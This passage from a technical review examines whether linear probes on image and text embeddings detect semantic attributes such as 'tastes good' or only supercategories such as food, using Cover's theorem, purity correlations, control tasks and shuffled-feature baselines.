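Real embeddings are also unlikely to meet the first two assumptions, which makes the problem worse. If the attribute coordinates cannot classify every concept correctly, using the category can improve the probe's accuracy as well as its margin. Kumar and colleagues drop the assumptions in their experiments on text models, but these mainly test methods that use probes to erase information from embeddings.

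### Too few concepts for the number of dimensions

A probe can fit its training data perfectly without detecting anything meaningful if the embeddings have enough dimensions. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often this is possible. For $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, there are $2^p$ ways to label each point positive or negative. The number of these labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

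$$C(p, N) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \binom{p-1}{k}$$

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which roughly means that they do not line up in special ways. If there are no more points than dimensions, a boundary exists for every labelling. If there are exactly twice as many points as dimensions, it exists for half of them. The note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives an approximation for large numbers of points:

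$$\text{separable share} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{2N - p}{\sqrt{p}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In each round of the standard procedure on McRae×THINGS, a probe trains on about 1,483 concepts. The share of labellings that a linear probe could fit perfectly depends on the embedding:

| Embedding | Dimensions | Separable labellings of 1,483 concepts |
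|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2,048 | all |
| Large image encoders such as DINOv2 | 1,024 | all but fewer than one in $10^{40}$ |
| GloVe and FastText word vectors | 300 | fewer than one in $10^{100}$ |

The probe's constant $b$ adds one dimension, which hardly changes these figures. With 1,024 dimensions, a researcher could label every concept by coin toss and still expect to find a boundary that fits all the labels. So a perfect fit to the training concepts is no evidence that the embedding encodes taste, or even food.

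This conclusion does not apply to the 300-dimensional word vectors, for which a perfect fit to coin-toss labels is practically impossible. However, 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a page on pattern recognition, criticises Cover's approach for treating all labellings as equally probable, which they never are in practice. Word vectors group foods together, so a boundary in 300 dimensions might separate foods from everything else, even though almost no random labelling can be separated this way. A perfect fit would then show that the labels are related to the embeddings, but not whether they are related through the attribute or the category.

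Even word vectors come close to the threshold when the dataset is smaller. Lucy and Gauthier had 597 concepts and 300 dimensions, and for those numbers the approximation gives about 55% of labellings as linearly separable. They describe their basic model as extremely prone to overfitting, because most features also had only a few positive examples.

Testing on unseen concepts can show that a probe has only fitted random labels, but it rarely shows that a probe detects the category instead of the attribute. Spare dimensions make the problem worse, because the probe can use them to fit the exceptions in its training data individually.

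To see how, add a third coordinate to the earlier example, for some peculiarity of raw flour, such as being a powder. Plum is now at (3, 1, 0), chair at (−3, −1, 0) and raw flour, a negative training example, at (3, −1, 4). The maximum-margin weights are proportional to (12, 13, −18), and the scores are:

| Concept | Position | In the training data? | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plum | (3, 1, 0) | yes | 49 | yes |
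| Chair | (−3, −1, 0) | yes | −49 | yes |
| Raw flour | (3, −1, 4) | yes | −49 | yes |
| A bad-tasting food that is not a powder | (3, −1, 0) | no | 23 | no |
| Mint toothpaste | (−3, 1, 0) | no | −23 | no |

Without the third coordinate, the probe had to rely on taste alone to fit raw flour. Once that coordinate is added, the probe fits raw flour largely by giving powders a negative weight, and it still makes errors on unseen concepts whose taste and category disagree. An embedding with 1,024 dimensions has many such incidental features that a probe can use to fit exceptions, so a few exceptions in the training data may do little to reduce its reliance on the category.

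### Evidence from image probes

The same problem occurred in the experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, where probes whose training images never showed an object still detected it with 74% accuracy. The researchers trained each probe on only 100 images, far fewer than the number of dimensions. As Cover's formula predicts, the standard probes fitted their training images perfectly for all 148 kinds of object.

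The researchers also examined what the standard probes responded to. They took the probe for cars and generated synthetic images that matched its weight vector as closely as possible. The images appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road. They then subtracted the part of the weight vector that pointed in the same direction as the probe trained on mistaken images:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - (v_{\text{mistaken}} \cdot v)\, v_{\text{mistaken}}$$

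Both vectors on the right have a length of 1. After the subtraction, vegetation and roads were much less prominent in the synthetic images. At the average similarity of 0.62 between the two kinds of probe, the subtracted part would make up about 38% of the squared length of the weight vector.

In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the object. The average accuracy of the standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. The accuracy of probes that summed the embedding over all positions in the image, and so had far fewer weights to fit, fell from 85% to 57%. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore helped only a little.

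The drop probably overstates how much the probes relied on backgrounds. Pasting an object into an unrelated scene produces an unusual image, which may disturb the network's representation of the object. But the accuracy of probes trained to match the outline of the object in each image fell much less, from 63% to 59%, so unusual images alone do not seem to account for the whole drop.

These experiments concern objects and their surroundings, such as cars and roads, rather than attributes and supercategories. But they show that ordinary linear probes, with no regularisation and many dimensions, rely heavily on features that merely accompany the target, as the theory predicts.

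### Regularisation and difference-of-means probes

Regularisation limits overfitting by penalising large weights during training. Oneata et al. and Lysnæs-Larsen et al. trained their probes without it. Lucy and Gauthier used an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. They chose its strength separately for each feature by leaving out one concept at a time and checking how well the probe predicted it.

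This procedure discourages a probe from fitting the peculiarities of single concepts, but not from using the category. The left-out concept comes from the same dataset as the others, so a probe that detects food will usually predict that concept's taste correctly. In the example of plum and chair, an L2 penalty of any strength shortens the weight vector but leaves its direction at (3, 1). An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, makes the result worse because it puts all the weight on the coordinate with the largest difference, so the probe uses only the category.

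A *difference-of-means* probe doesn't search for a boundary at all. Its weight vector is the average embedding of the positive examples minus the average embedding of the negative ones:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

The probe labels a concept "yes" when its score is above the midpoint between the two averages' scores. Logistic regression with a very strong L2 penalty gives almost the same direction, if the penalty does not apply to the constant $b$.

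This probe relies on averages, so it cannot use a spare dimension to fit a single exception. For the same reason, it responds weakly to matched negatives. Suppose all the positive examples are at (3, 1), a share $q$ of the negatives are bad-tasting foods at (3, −1), and the other negatives are at (−3, −1). The weight vector is $(6 - 6q, 2)$. If a tenth of the negatives are bad-tasting foods, the vector is (5.4, 2), and the category still has the larger weight.

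With these weights, the probe labels even the bad-tasting foods in its own training data as tasting good. It classifies them correctly only if they make up more than two-thirds of the negatives. A maximum-margin classifier with the same two coordinates would arrive at the correct weights, (0, 1), with only one bad-tasting food in the training data.

In the tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, difference-of-means probes were 80% accurate on ordinary images and 54% accurate on images with replaced backgrounds, slightly below the standard probes on both. They worked well with few training images but did not improve as the number increased from 10 to 250, whereas the standard probes did. The researchers attribute this to averaging, because if a misleading feature appears in 99 of 100 positive images, the one image without it hardly changes the mean.

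## Correlating probe scores with supercategory purity

If probes detect categories, they should score higher on attributes that fall within one category than on attributes that cut across many. In what they call an initial analysis of possible confounds, Oneata and colleagues compared probe scores with supercategory purity over all the attributes in McRae×THINGS and found a moderate correlation for every trained model. Probes that rely on categories would produce this correlation, but so would several other factors, and supercategory purity is only a rough measure of how well a category can stand in for an attribute.

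### The calculation

The first step is to find each attribute's best-matching supercategory. For an attribute with extension $A$, a researcher counts how many of its concepts belong to each supercategory $S$, takes the largest count and divides it by the size of the extension:

$$\text{purity}(A) = \max_S \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A|}$$

An attribute's purity is the largest share of its concepts that belong to any one category. If 60 concepts have an attribute and 45 of them are animals, its purity is 45/60, or 0.75. Cluster analysis calculates a cluster's purity the same way, from the classes of its members.

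The second step pairs each attribute's purity, $x_a$, with the F1 selectivity of its probe, $y_a$. The third is to compute the Pearson correlation of the pairs:

$$r = \frac{\sum_a (x_a - \bar{x})(y_a - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_a (x_a - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_a (y_a - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over all attributes. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear trend. Oneata and colleagues repeated the calculation for 17 models. Purity depends only on the labels, so only the probes' scores change from model to model.

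Purity depends on which category labels a researcher uses. Oneata and colleagues took theirs from THINGS but do not specify which version. "Tastes good" applies to 335 concepts, but the labels that online workers chose in 2019 include only 137 foods, so its purity under those labels cannot exceed 0.41. Hebart and colleagues also assigned categories automatically from WordNet, which gave 151 foods and a maximum of 0.45. Only 85 concepts are foods in both versions. The later labels of Stoinski and colleagues include 295 foods, which raises the maximum to 0.88.

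Purity also depends on how the labels treat subcategories. The 2019 workers rarely placed a concept in two categories, so their labels don't count some birds and insects as animals. The 83 concepts that lay eggs would therefore be split among several categories, making the attribute look less pure than under labels that list every bird as an animal.

### The results

The table gives the correlations that Oneata and colleagues report, with each model's average selectivity for comparison. The last column is the square of the correlation.

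| Model | Training data | Average selectivity | $r$ | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image encoder | images and text | 48.4 | 0.594 | 0.35 |
| FastText | text | 40.2 | 0.578 | 0.33 |
| Numberbatch | text and a knowledge graph | 44.1 | 0.573 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | images and text | 45.0 | 0.565 | 0.32 |
| GloVe | text | 39.1 | 0.564 | 0.32 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 50.1 | 0.561 | 0.31 |
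| PaliGemma | images and text | 49.9 | 0.554 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | images and text | 46.8 | 0.553 | 0.31 |
| DINOv2 | images | 44.5 | 0.552 | 0.30 |
| CLIP, text encoder | images and text | 43.0 | 0.550 | 0.30 |
| Swin-V2 | images | 47.0 | 0.545 | 0.30 |
| Gemma | text | 49.8 | 0.543 | 0.29 |
| Max ViT (IN-21K) | images with class labels | 43.3 | 0.542 | 0.29 |
| DeBERTa v3 | text | 45.5 | 0.536 | 0.29 |
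| ViT-MAE | images | 35.6 | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| Max ViT (IN-1K) | images with class labels | 29.0 | 0.413 | 0.17 |
| SigLIP, untrained | none | 15.4 | 0.339 | 0.11 |

Fourteen of the 17 correlations lie between 0.536 and 0.594. Oneata and colleagues point out that the three highest belong to a mixed group of models, CLIP, FastText and Numberbatch. CLIP is an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, while the other two are sets of word vectors. CLIP's probes are also considerably more accurate than FastText's. Among the top 14 models, neither the type of training data nor average selectivity has a clear relationship with the correlation.

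The three models with the lowest selectivity also have the three lowest correlations. Their probes may still rely on categories as much as the other models' probes do. Scores from poor embeddings may contain more random error, which would pull the correlations towards zero.

With 278 attributes, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.67 for a correlation of 0.594 and about 0.45 to 0.62 for Gemma's 0.543. The standard formula for these intervals treats the attributes as independent, but "has a beak", "has feathers" and "is a bird" apply to nearly the same concepts, so the true uncertainty is larger. Estimates of the differences between models are more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the models were tested on the same attributes. But the differences are too small to rank the models by how much their probes depend on categories.

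### What an r² of 0.3 means

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one variable that a linear fit on the other accounts for. For most of these models, purity accounts for about 30% of the variance in selectivity *between attributes*. The other 70% comes from other differences between attributes, random error and any nonlinear relationship between purity and selectivity.

An $r^2$ of 0.3 improves predictions of a score only modestly. If selectivity has a standard deviation of 20 points across attributes, guessing the average every time gives a typical error of about 20 points. Predicting each score from the attribute's purity reduces that error to $20 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.3}$, or about 17 points.

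An $r^2$ of 0.3 means that a linear fit on purity accounts for 30% of the variance in scores across probes. It does not mean that 30% of a probe's score comes from detecting the category, or that 30% of the probes detect categories. If every probe scored 40 points higher because the embeddings encode categories, the correlation with purity would stay the same, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

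### A lower correlation on fewer attributes

Fircă and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the first study, calculated the same correlation for four image encoders. With ordinary random splits, they found values of 0.36 for SigLIP and Swin-V2, 0.37 for DINOv3 and 0.39 for CLIP. The first study found much higher values, 0.55 to 0.59, for the three encoders that appear in both studies.

The choice of attributes may explain much of the difference. To compare random splits with splits that hold out whole categories, Fircă and colleagues kept only the 211 attributes that they could divide in all these ways. The attributes they dropped probably included many of the purest, since an attribute found in only one category cannot have positive examples on both sides of a split by category.

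Removing one end of a range lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. If the standard deviation of purity falls to a fraction $u$ of its former value, and the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.56$ and $u = 0.6$, this gives 0.38. Fircă and colleagues don't report how much the spread of purity shrank, and they also made other changes, using the 53 categories of THINGSplus and giving the positive and negative classes equal total weight in training. The comparison still shows that the size of the correlation depends heavily on which attributes a study includes, so a value from one study is not a fixed property of a model.

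### The untrained encoder

The untrained SigLIP encoder has random weights, so its embeddings cannot contain learned knowledge of foods or animals. Its probe scores still correlate with supercategory purity at 0.339, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.44.

One possible reason is that a network with random weights still passes on some information about its input. Photographs of animals often contain grass, and photographs of food often contain plates and warm colours. A probe could use these patterns to detect a category, which would help it most on pure attributes. The correlation would then reflect a category confound that comes from the photographs rather than from anything the model learned.

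Alternatively, some attributes may be easier to predict from any embedding because of how common they are or how consistently they are labeled. If these attributes also tend to be pure, probe scores will correlate with purity even if no probe detects a category.

Oneata and colleagues also correlated the models' scores with each other across attributes, and the results make the baseline more important. The untrained encoder's scores correlate with those of every trained model at between 0.70 and 0.83. The correlation is 0.73 even for Gemma, which learned from text alone and whose embeddings contain nothing from the photographs. The attributes that are easiest for a good language model are largely the same ones that are easiest for an untrained image network. Much of the variation in scores must therefore come from the attributes and their labels rather than from what a particular model has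 learned.

A trained model's correlation should therefore be compared with 0.34 rather than zero. Training adds to the correlation, but less than 0.56 alone suggests.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Fircă and colleagues interpret a high correlation as evidence that probes rely on features specific to a supercategory. The correlation alone cannot establish this, because it is calculated across a set of attributes using only one score for each, not the probes' individual answers. If one probe detects taste and another detects food, and both make 50 errors of the same kinds, they have the same score, so replacing one with the other would not change the correlation.

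#### Attribute types

McRae×THINGS contains 29 taxonomic attributes, including "is a mammal" and "is food", which are themselves categories. These have high purity almost by definition, and they are among the easiest to predict. "Is a mammal" has the highest score on every model. A probe for this attribute should detect mammals, yet the attribute raises the correlation between score and purity as much as a confounded one would.

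An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the 29 taxonomic attributes average 0.95 in purity and 80 in selectivity, and the other 249 average 0.50 and 47. Suppose also that purity and selectivity are unrelated within each group, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 18 points. The correlation over all 278 attributes is then about 0.28, even though purity is unrelated to selectivity among the 249 non-taxonomic attributes.

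Other types of attribute may contribute in the same way. Attributes to do with motion and taste are also easy to predict, and most of them apply to animals or foods. "Different sizes" has the lowest score on every model, and it could apply to things of almost any kind. But it is vague as well as impure, so a probe might fail on it because it is unclear which concepts have it.

#### Base rates

How common an attribute is affects both its probe score and its purity. An attribute that applies to more concepts than the largest category contains cannot have a purity of 1. The average F1 expected from guessing is 11.4 points, which corresponds to an attribute that applies to about 211 concepts. Food is the only THINGSplus category larger than this. The next largest, animal, has 177 members, so an attribute of 211 concepts could have a purity of at most 0.84 if animal were its best match.

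Very rare attributes tend to have higher purity even if they have nothing to do with categories. Among ten concepts chosen at random, two or three will often fall in the same category, which gives a purity of 0.2 or 0.3 by chance.

F1 selectivity also depends on the base rate. A perfect probe has an F1 of 1, so the maximum selectivity is 1 minus the base rate. This is 0.82 for "tastes good" and 0.98 for an attribute with 30 concepts. The higher maximum would make rare attributes score higher as well as look purer, creating a positive correlation between score and purity. However, rare attributes also have fewer positive examples for a probe to learn from, which lowers their scores. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger, so a study has to measure it.

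#### Label noise

Errors in the labels can lower purity and selectivity together. Suppose 50 concepts have an attribute, all of them animals, and a probe identifies them perfectly, so purity and F1 are both 1. Now suppose the labels wrongly include another 25 concepts from other categories. Purity falls to 50/75, or 0.67. The probe's predictions are still correct, but it now appears to miss 25 positives, and its F1 falls to $2 \times 50 / (50 + 75)$, or 0.80. If some attributes have noisier labels than others, this alone makes pure attributes score higher.

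#### Labels that follow category lines

GPT-4o may have relied on categories when it labelled the concepts. The short definitions in its prompts could have encouraged this, because dictionary definitions usually begin with a category, as in "a plum is a kind of fruit". If GPT-4o answered "yes" for nearly every food, its labels for "tastes good" would be close to labels for "is food". The attribute would have high purity and its probe a high score, but the confound would be in the labels, and even a perfect probe would reproduce it.

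The check that Oneata and colleagues ran on the labels cannot rule this out, because a labeller that accepted every food as tasting good would also accept the foods that people had listed. To rule it out, people would have to judge a sample of the added pairs, especially those with foods that might not taste good.

#### Attributes that embeddings really do encode better

Even without these problems, pure attributes might score higher because embeddings represent them better. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, networks learn properties that occur together more easily than scattered ones. An embedding could therefore represent feathers clearly because they occur with beaks, wings and eggs.

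This explanation is hard to separate from the category confound because both predict that probes will do better on pure attributes. Their predictions differ for concepts that break the pattern, such as a plucked chicken or a feather boa, but a correlation over attributes contains no information about those concepts.

### Purity is the recall of the category rule

Purity is also an imperfect measure of how well a category could replace an attribute, because it is only the category rule's recall. Oneata and colleagues instead describe it, in the caption to their results, as the extent to which predicting the supercategory would lead to high precision.

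A probe that has learned the category "animal" guesses that every animal eats grass, so its precision is low even though the purity of "eats grass" is 1. The explanation is correct for a prediction in the other direction. If someone guesses that everything that eats grass is an animal, the share of correct guesses is the purity of "eats grass".

Both papers define the quantity in words as a share of the attribute's positive concepts, so the most natural reading is purity as defined here. Readers can check which formula produced the published values in the code, which Oneata and colleagues link to from the project's web page. If the code divided by the size of the category instead of the number of positive concepts, the correlations would describe the rule's precision.

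Recall also favours broad categories. Suppose 30 concepts in THINGS are grass-eating animals, all of them mammals and 16 of them farm animals. These counts are invented, but the category sizes in the table come from THINGSplus.

| Category | Members | Grass-eaters among them | Purity | Rule's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 177 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Mammal | 88 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Farm animal | 18 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

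Animal and mammal tie for the highest purity, and farm animal is far behind. F1 reverses the order. A probe that detected farm animals would do much better than one that detected animals, so the narrower category is the more serious competitor despite its lower purity.

Even probes that only detected categories would not have a correlation of 1 with purity, because purity ignores precision. Nobody has calculated what their correlation would be on this dataset. The lower end of the scale is the untrained encoder's correlation, which is not zero. A correlation of 0.56 therefore lies between that value and an unknown upper one.

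### Comparing each probe with the category rule

A better approach is to replace purity with the F1 of the best category rule:

$$R(A) = \max_S \frac{2|A \cap S|}{|A| + |S|}$$

A researcher can correlate $R(A)$ with the probes' F1 scores in the same way as purity. $R(A)$, unlike purity, is the score a probe would receive if it detected the best category perfectly.

The correlation would still describe only the set as a whole. To learn about one probe, a researcher can subtract the rule's F1 from the probe's:

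$$\text{gain}(A) = F_1^{\text{probe}}(A) - R(A)$$

The gain needs no correction for guessing, because the expected F1 of a random guess is the same for the probe and the rule, so it cancels out. A gain near zero means the score is no better than a category could produce. A clearly positive gain means the probe uses either something more specific than any labelled category or a combination of categories.

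The next table gives an example with five attributes. The counts and probe scores are invented, and the category sizes again come from THINGSplus.

| Attribute | Concepts | Purity | Rule's F1 | Probe's F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a beak | 30 | 1.00 (animal) | 0.95 (bird) | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Eats grass | 30 | 1.00 (animal) | 0.67 (farm animal) | 0.85 | +0.18 |
| Tastes good | 300 | 0.90 (food) | 0.91 (food) | 0.90 | −0.01 |
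| Has wheels | 100 | 0.55 (vehicle) | 0.65 (vehicle) | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| Is dangerous | 300 | 0.20 (animal) | 0.26 (weapon) | 0.50 | +0.24 |

Three of the five probes clearly outperform the best category rule, although the correlation of 0.95 between the probes' selectivity and purity looks like strong evidence of a confound. The probes for beaks and taste don't clearly outperform the rule. "Has a beak" and "eats grass" have the same purity, but only the score for "eats grass" is evidence of something beyond a category.

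The example also shows that a higher correlation need not mean greater reliance on categories. Replacing the probes with the category rules, which use only categories, would give a correlation of 0.91 between selectivity and purity, lower than the probes' 0.95.

For a fair comparison, the researcher should choose the best category using the training concepts and score the rule on the same test concepts as the probe. Choosing among 53 categories after seeing the test labels would give the rule an advantage, especially on rare attributes. Missing food labels would lower the rule's F1 and so inflate the probe's gain over it. One remedy is to train a second probe on labels for "is food" and score its predictions against the labels for "tastes good", because this probe can recognise foods that the category labels left out.

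When the rule's F1 is already high, even a perfect probe has little room to improve on it. For "tastes good" in the table, the largest possible gain is 0.09. In that case, a researcher can look directly at the exceptions, meaning the concepts on which the rule and the labels disagree:

$$E = (A \setminus S) \cup (S \setminus A)$$

The first part contains things that taste good but are not foods, and the second contains foods that do not taste good. If 30 of the 300 good-tasting concepts are not foods, and 25 foods do not taste good, there are 55 exceptions in total. A probe that detects taste should get most of them right. Each test set in a five-way split contains only about 11 exceptions, but a researcher can use all 55 by combining the results from the five test sets. For "has a beak", there would be only three exceptions, too few to decide the question.

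### Controlling for other differences between attributes

Partial correlation can remove the effect of a third variable, such as the base rate, on the relationship between purity and selectivity. If $x$ is purity, $y$ is selectivity and $z$ is the base rate, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation is the correlation between purity ($x$) and selectivity ($y$) that remains after removing each one's linear relationship with the base rate ($z$). Ignoring the base rate could make the relationship look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose the ordinary correlation is 0.55, and common attributes are less pure, with $r_{xz} = -0.5$. If common attributes also have lower selectivity, with $r_{yz} = -0.4$, the partial correlation is 0.44. If they have higher selectivity because the probe has more positive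 examples, with $r_{yz} = 0.3$, it is 0.85.

Neither paper reports how purity or selectivity correlates with the base rate, so a reader cannot calculate this from the published numbers. The published numbers do allow a different control, which uses the untrained encoder's scores as $z$. Those scores reflect whatever makes an attribute easy without any learning, including its base rate and some of its label noise. For Gemma, the correlation with purity is 0.543, the correlation with the untrained encoder's scores is 0.73, and the untrained encoder's own correlation with purity is 0.339. The partial correlation is

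$$\frac{0.543 - 0.73 \times 0.339}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.73^2)(1 - 0.339^2)}} \approx 0.46$$

The same calculation gives about 0.53 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.48 for SigLIP, 0.46 for Swin-V2, 0.41 for ViT-MAE and 0.25 for Max ViT (IN-1K). These figures assume that Oneata and colleagues used the same scores for both sets of correlations.

For the stronger models, most of the relationship with purity therefore remains after controlling for the untrained encoder's scores. Training improves scores more on pure attributes than on impure ones, beyond what those scores would predict. Base rates and noisy labels are therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation, although the control is imperfect because the untrained encoder's scores are noisy. The control also doesn't show whether the embeddings encode pure attributes better or the probes detect the category instead, since training would strengthen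 both effects.

A fuller analysis would use a regression that controls for the base rate, the type of attribute and how much people disagree about the labels. It would leave out the 29 taxonomic attributes, because a probe for one of these should detect the category. The regression could show whether category overlap predicts scores among otherwise similar attributes, but only the gain and the exceptions are evidence about a particular probe.

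No published study appears to have reported any of these statistics for attribute probes. The two papers that correlate scores with purity don't report the category rule's F1, the probes' gains over it, or a partial correlation. Sommerauer and Fokkens earlier correlated classifier scores with the average cosine similarity of an attribute's positive examples, but that correlation also describes a set of attributes rather than a single probe. Computing the category rule's F1 and the gain would require no new models or embeddings, since the attribute labels, category labels and probing code are all public.

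## What random-label and shuffled-feature baselines rule out

The baselines that probing studies report randomise the labels, the target features or the model's weights. A probe that clearly beats such a baseline must be using some real relationship between embeddings and labels. But randomising the labels destroys their relationship with both the category and the attribute, so a probe that detects food beats a random-label baseline as easily as one that detects taste.

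### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a random-label baseline for probes that identify parts of speech. Such a probe takes a language model's vector for each word in a sentence and outputs one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. The probe can be accurate even if the vectors contain little information about grammar, because it can learn to recognise individual words and memorise their usual tags.

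To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag. If "dog" drew the verb tag, it counted as a verb in every sentence. They drew the random tags with about the same frequencies as the real ones and trained the same type of probe to predict them. A random tag has nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can predict it only by recognising the word. They call predicting these tags a *control task*, and they define *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

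The table shows their results for ELMo, a 2018 language model. In the last row, untrained layers replace ELMo's upper layers, but the word vectors below them are still the trained ones.

| Vectors | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
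| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural network is slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it also learns nearly all the random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes are more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

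### How F1 selectivity differs

Oneata and colleagues cite this work for their selectivity score, which they compute by subtracting the F1 expected of a probe that has learned only how common the attribute is. They did not train any probes on random labels.

For attribute probes, this shortcut loses little. As Hewitt and Liang note, a probe can recall a random label only for words in its training data. Each concept, such as plum, has a single embedding that is in either the training set or the test set, so memorising its label doesn't help on the test. A probe trained on random labels would therefore score at chance on unseen concepts, even if it fitted the training concepts perfectly.

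Chance here is close to the base rate. If a share $b$ of the concepts have the random label and the probe answers "yes" for an unrelated share $q$, its precision is about $b$ and its recall about $q$, so

$$F_1 \approx \frac{2bq}{b + q}$$

When $q$ equals $b$, this is $b$, the amount that F1 selectivity subtracts. A probe that predicted the label for 30% of concepts when 18% had it would score 0.225, slightly more than 0.18.

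A real control task would matter more if a researcher probed each photograph separately instead of averaging them. A random split would then put photographs of plums in both the training and test sets, and the probe could memorise that plums are labelled positive.

The base-rate correction also cannot change how models rank on average, because it depends only on the labels and so lowers every model's average by the same 11.4 points. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity depends on the vectors as well, which is why it was able to reverse the order of ELMo's two layers.

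### The category rule under both corrections

Neither correction lowers the score of a category detector by much. Suppose that 287 of the 295 foods in THINGSplus are among the 335 concepts that GPT-4o marked as tasting good. The food rule then has an F1 of

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 287}{335 + 295} \approx 0.91$$

Guessing at the base rate gives 0.18, so the rule has an F1 selectivity of about 73 points without using any information about taste. If only 250 of the foods tasted good, its selectivity would still be 61 points, well above SigLIP's average of 50.1 over all attributes.

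Training a probe on random labels would not help either. Random labels are no more common among foods than among chairs, so a probe that can detect food gains nothing from it on the control task. Its control score stays at chance, and subtracting that score leaves the category's whole contribution in place. (Shuffling the labels only within each category would preserve the category's share.)

Choosing probes by their selectivity could favour category detectors. Hewitt and Liang found that restricting a probe's capacity often raised its selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Limiting the linear tagging probe's weight matrix to rank 10, for example, raised selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 and lowered accuracy only from 97.2% to 97.0%. Such limits make it harder to memorise thousands of words, but a food detector needs only one direction in the embedding space. Training on fewer examples also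 raised selectivity for tagging, but for a taste probe it would remove some of the few exceptions, such as raw flour, that distinguish taste from food.

### The untrained encoder

An encoder with random weights is a different kind of baseline, because the labels stay correct but the model has learned nothing. Oneata and colleagues trained probes on the untrained SigLIP encoder. Averaged over all attributes, the probes had a precision of 26.2, a recall of 28.0, an F1 of 26.8 and a selectivity of 15.4.

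The raw image statistics that an untrained network passes on, such as colour and texture, are apparently enough to beat guessing by that margin. They are not enough to explain the trained SigLIP's 50.1, so the trained encoder must give a linear probe something usable that the raw statistics do not.

Training may still have taught the encoder only the category. An encoder that learned to distinguish foods from animals and furniture, but nothing about taste, would score far higher on "tastes good" than its untrained version. Comparing the two doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of category either, because the untrained encoder's scores also correlate with supercategory purity.

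The untrained encoder is a more informative baseline on the Binder ratings, where probes predict a number instead of a yes-or-no label. It had a typical error of 1.43 rating points, compared with 0.71 for the trained SigLIP. Max ViT, which was trained to classify about 1.3 million labelled photographs, had an error of 1.37, only slightly lower than the untrained encoder's, so its result on these ratings is little evidence that it learned anything about the attributes.

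Oneata and colleagues did not test an untrained text model. Comparing trained and untrained models by accuracy alone can mislead, as the ELMo results show. Probes on ELMo's second layer are only slightly more accurate than probes on untrained layers (96.6% versus 96.3%), but their selectivity is almost 11 points higher.

### Shuffled features

Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, randomised the feature norms. They studied *property inference*, in which one model, rather than a separate probe for each attribute, predicts all of a concept's features from its embedding.

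Their embeddings came from layer 0 of BERT, a language model from Google. This layer holds one fixed vector of 768 numbers for each word or word fragment, before the model uses any context. They mapped these vectors to the McRae norms with *partial least squares regression*, which finds a direction in the embeddings and a direction in the features along which the concepts vary together as strongly as possible. The method repeats this to find more such pairs, called components, then predicts every feature from a concept's position on them.

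Herasimchyk and colleagues used 25 components for the 2,526 McRae features. They criticise earlier studies, which often used between 50 and 300, for overfitting. Increasing the number from 25 to 300 raised the score on training concepts from 0.33 to 0.79, while the score on unseen concepts fell from 0.25 to 0.24.

The score is *F1@10*. For each unseen concept, the researchers took the ten features with the highest predicted values and compared them with the concept's features in the norms. Concepts have 13.4 features on average, so a score of 0.25 means about three of the ten are correct.

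They compared the real norms with three altered versions:

- In the *shuffled* norms, each concept keeps its number of features but receives random ones.
- In the norms with *random hypernyms*, only the category labels change. Raven loses "bird", "animal" and "scavenger" and might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building.
- In the norms with *random numbers*, every cell of the table holds a random value, so no feature is absent from any concept.

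They also estimated an upper bound by using the method to predict the norms from the norms themselves. The last column gives *neighbourhood accuracy*, the share of a concept's ten nearest neighbours in the norms that are also among its nearest neighbours in the predictions.

| McRae norms | F1@10 | Upper bound | Neighbourhood accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Random hypernyms | 0.23 | not reported | not reported |
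| Shuffled | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that a good score does not show that the embeddings encode the features. Random features are partly predictable, and the real score is so close to its upper bound that it may depend more on the limits of the method than on what the embeddings contain.

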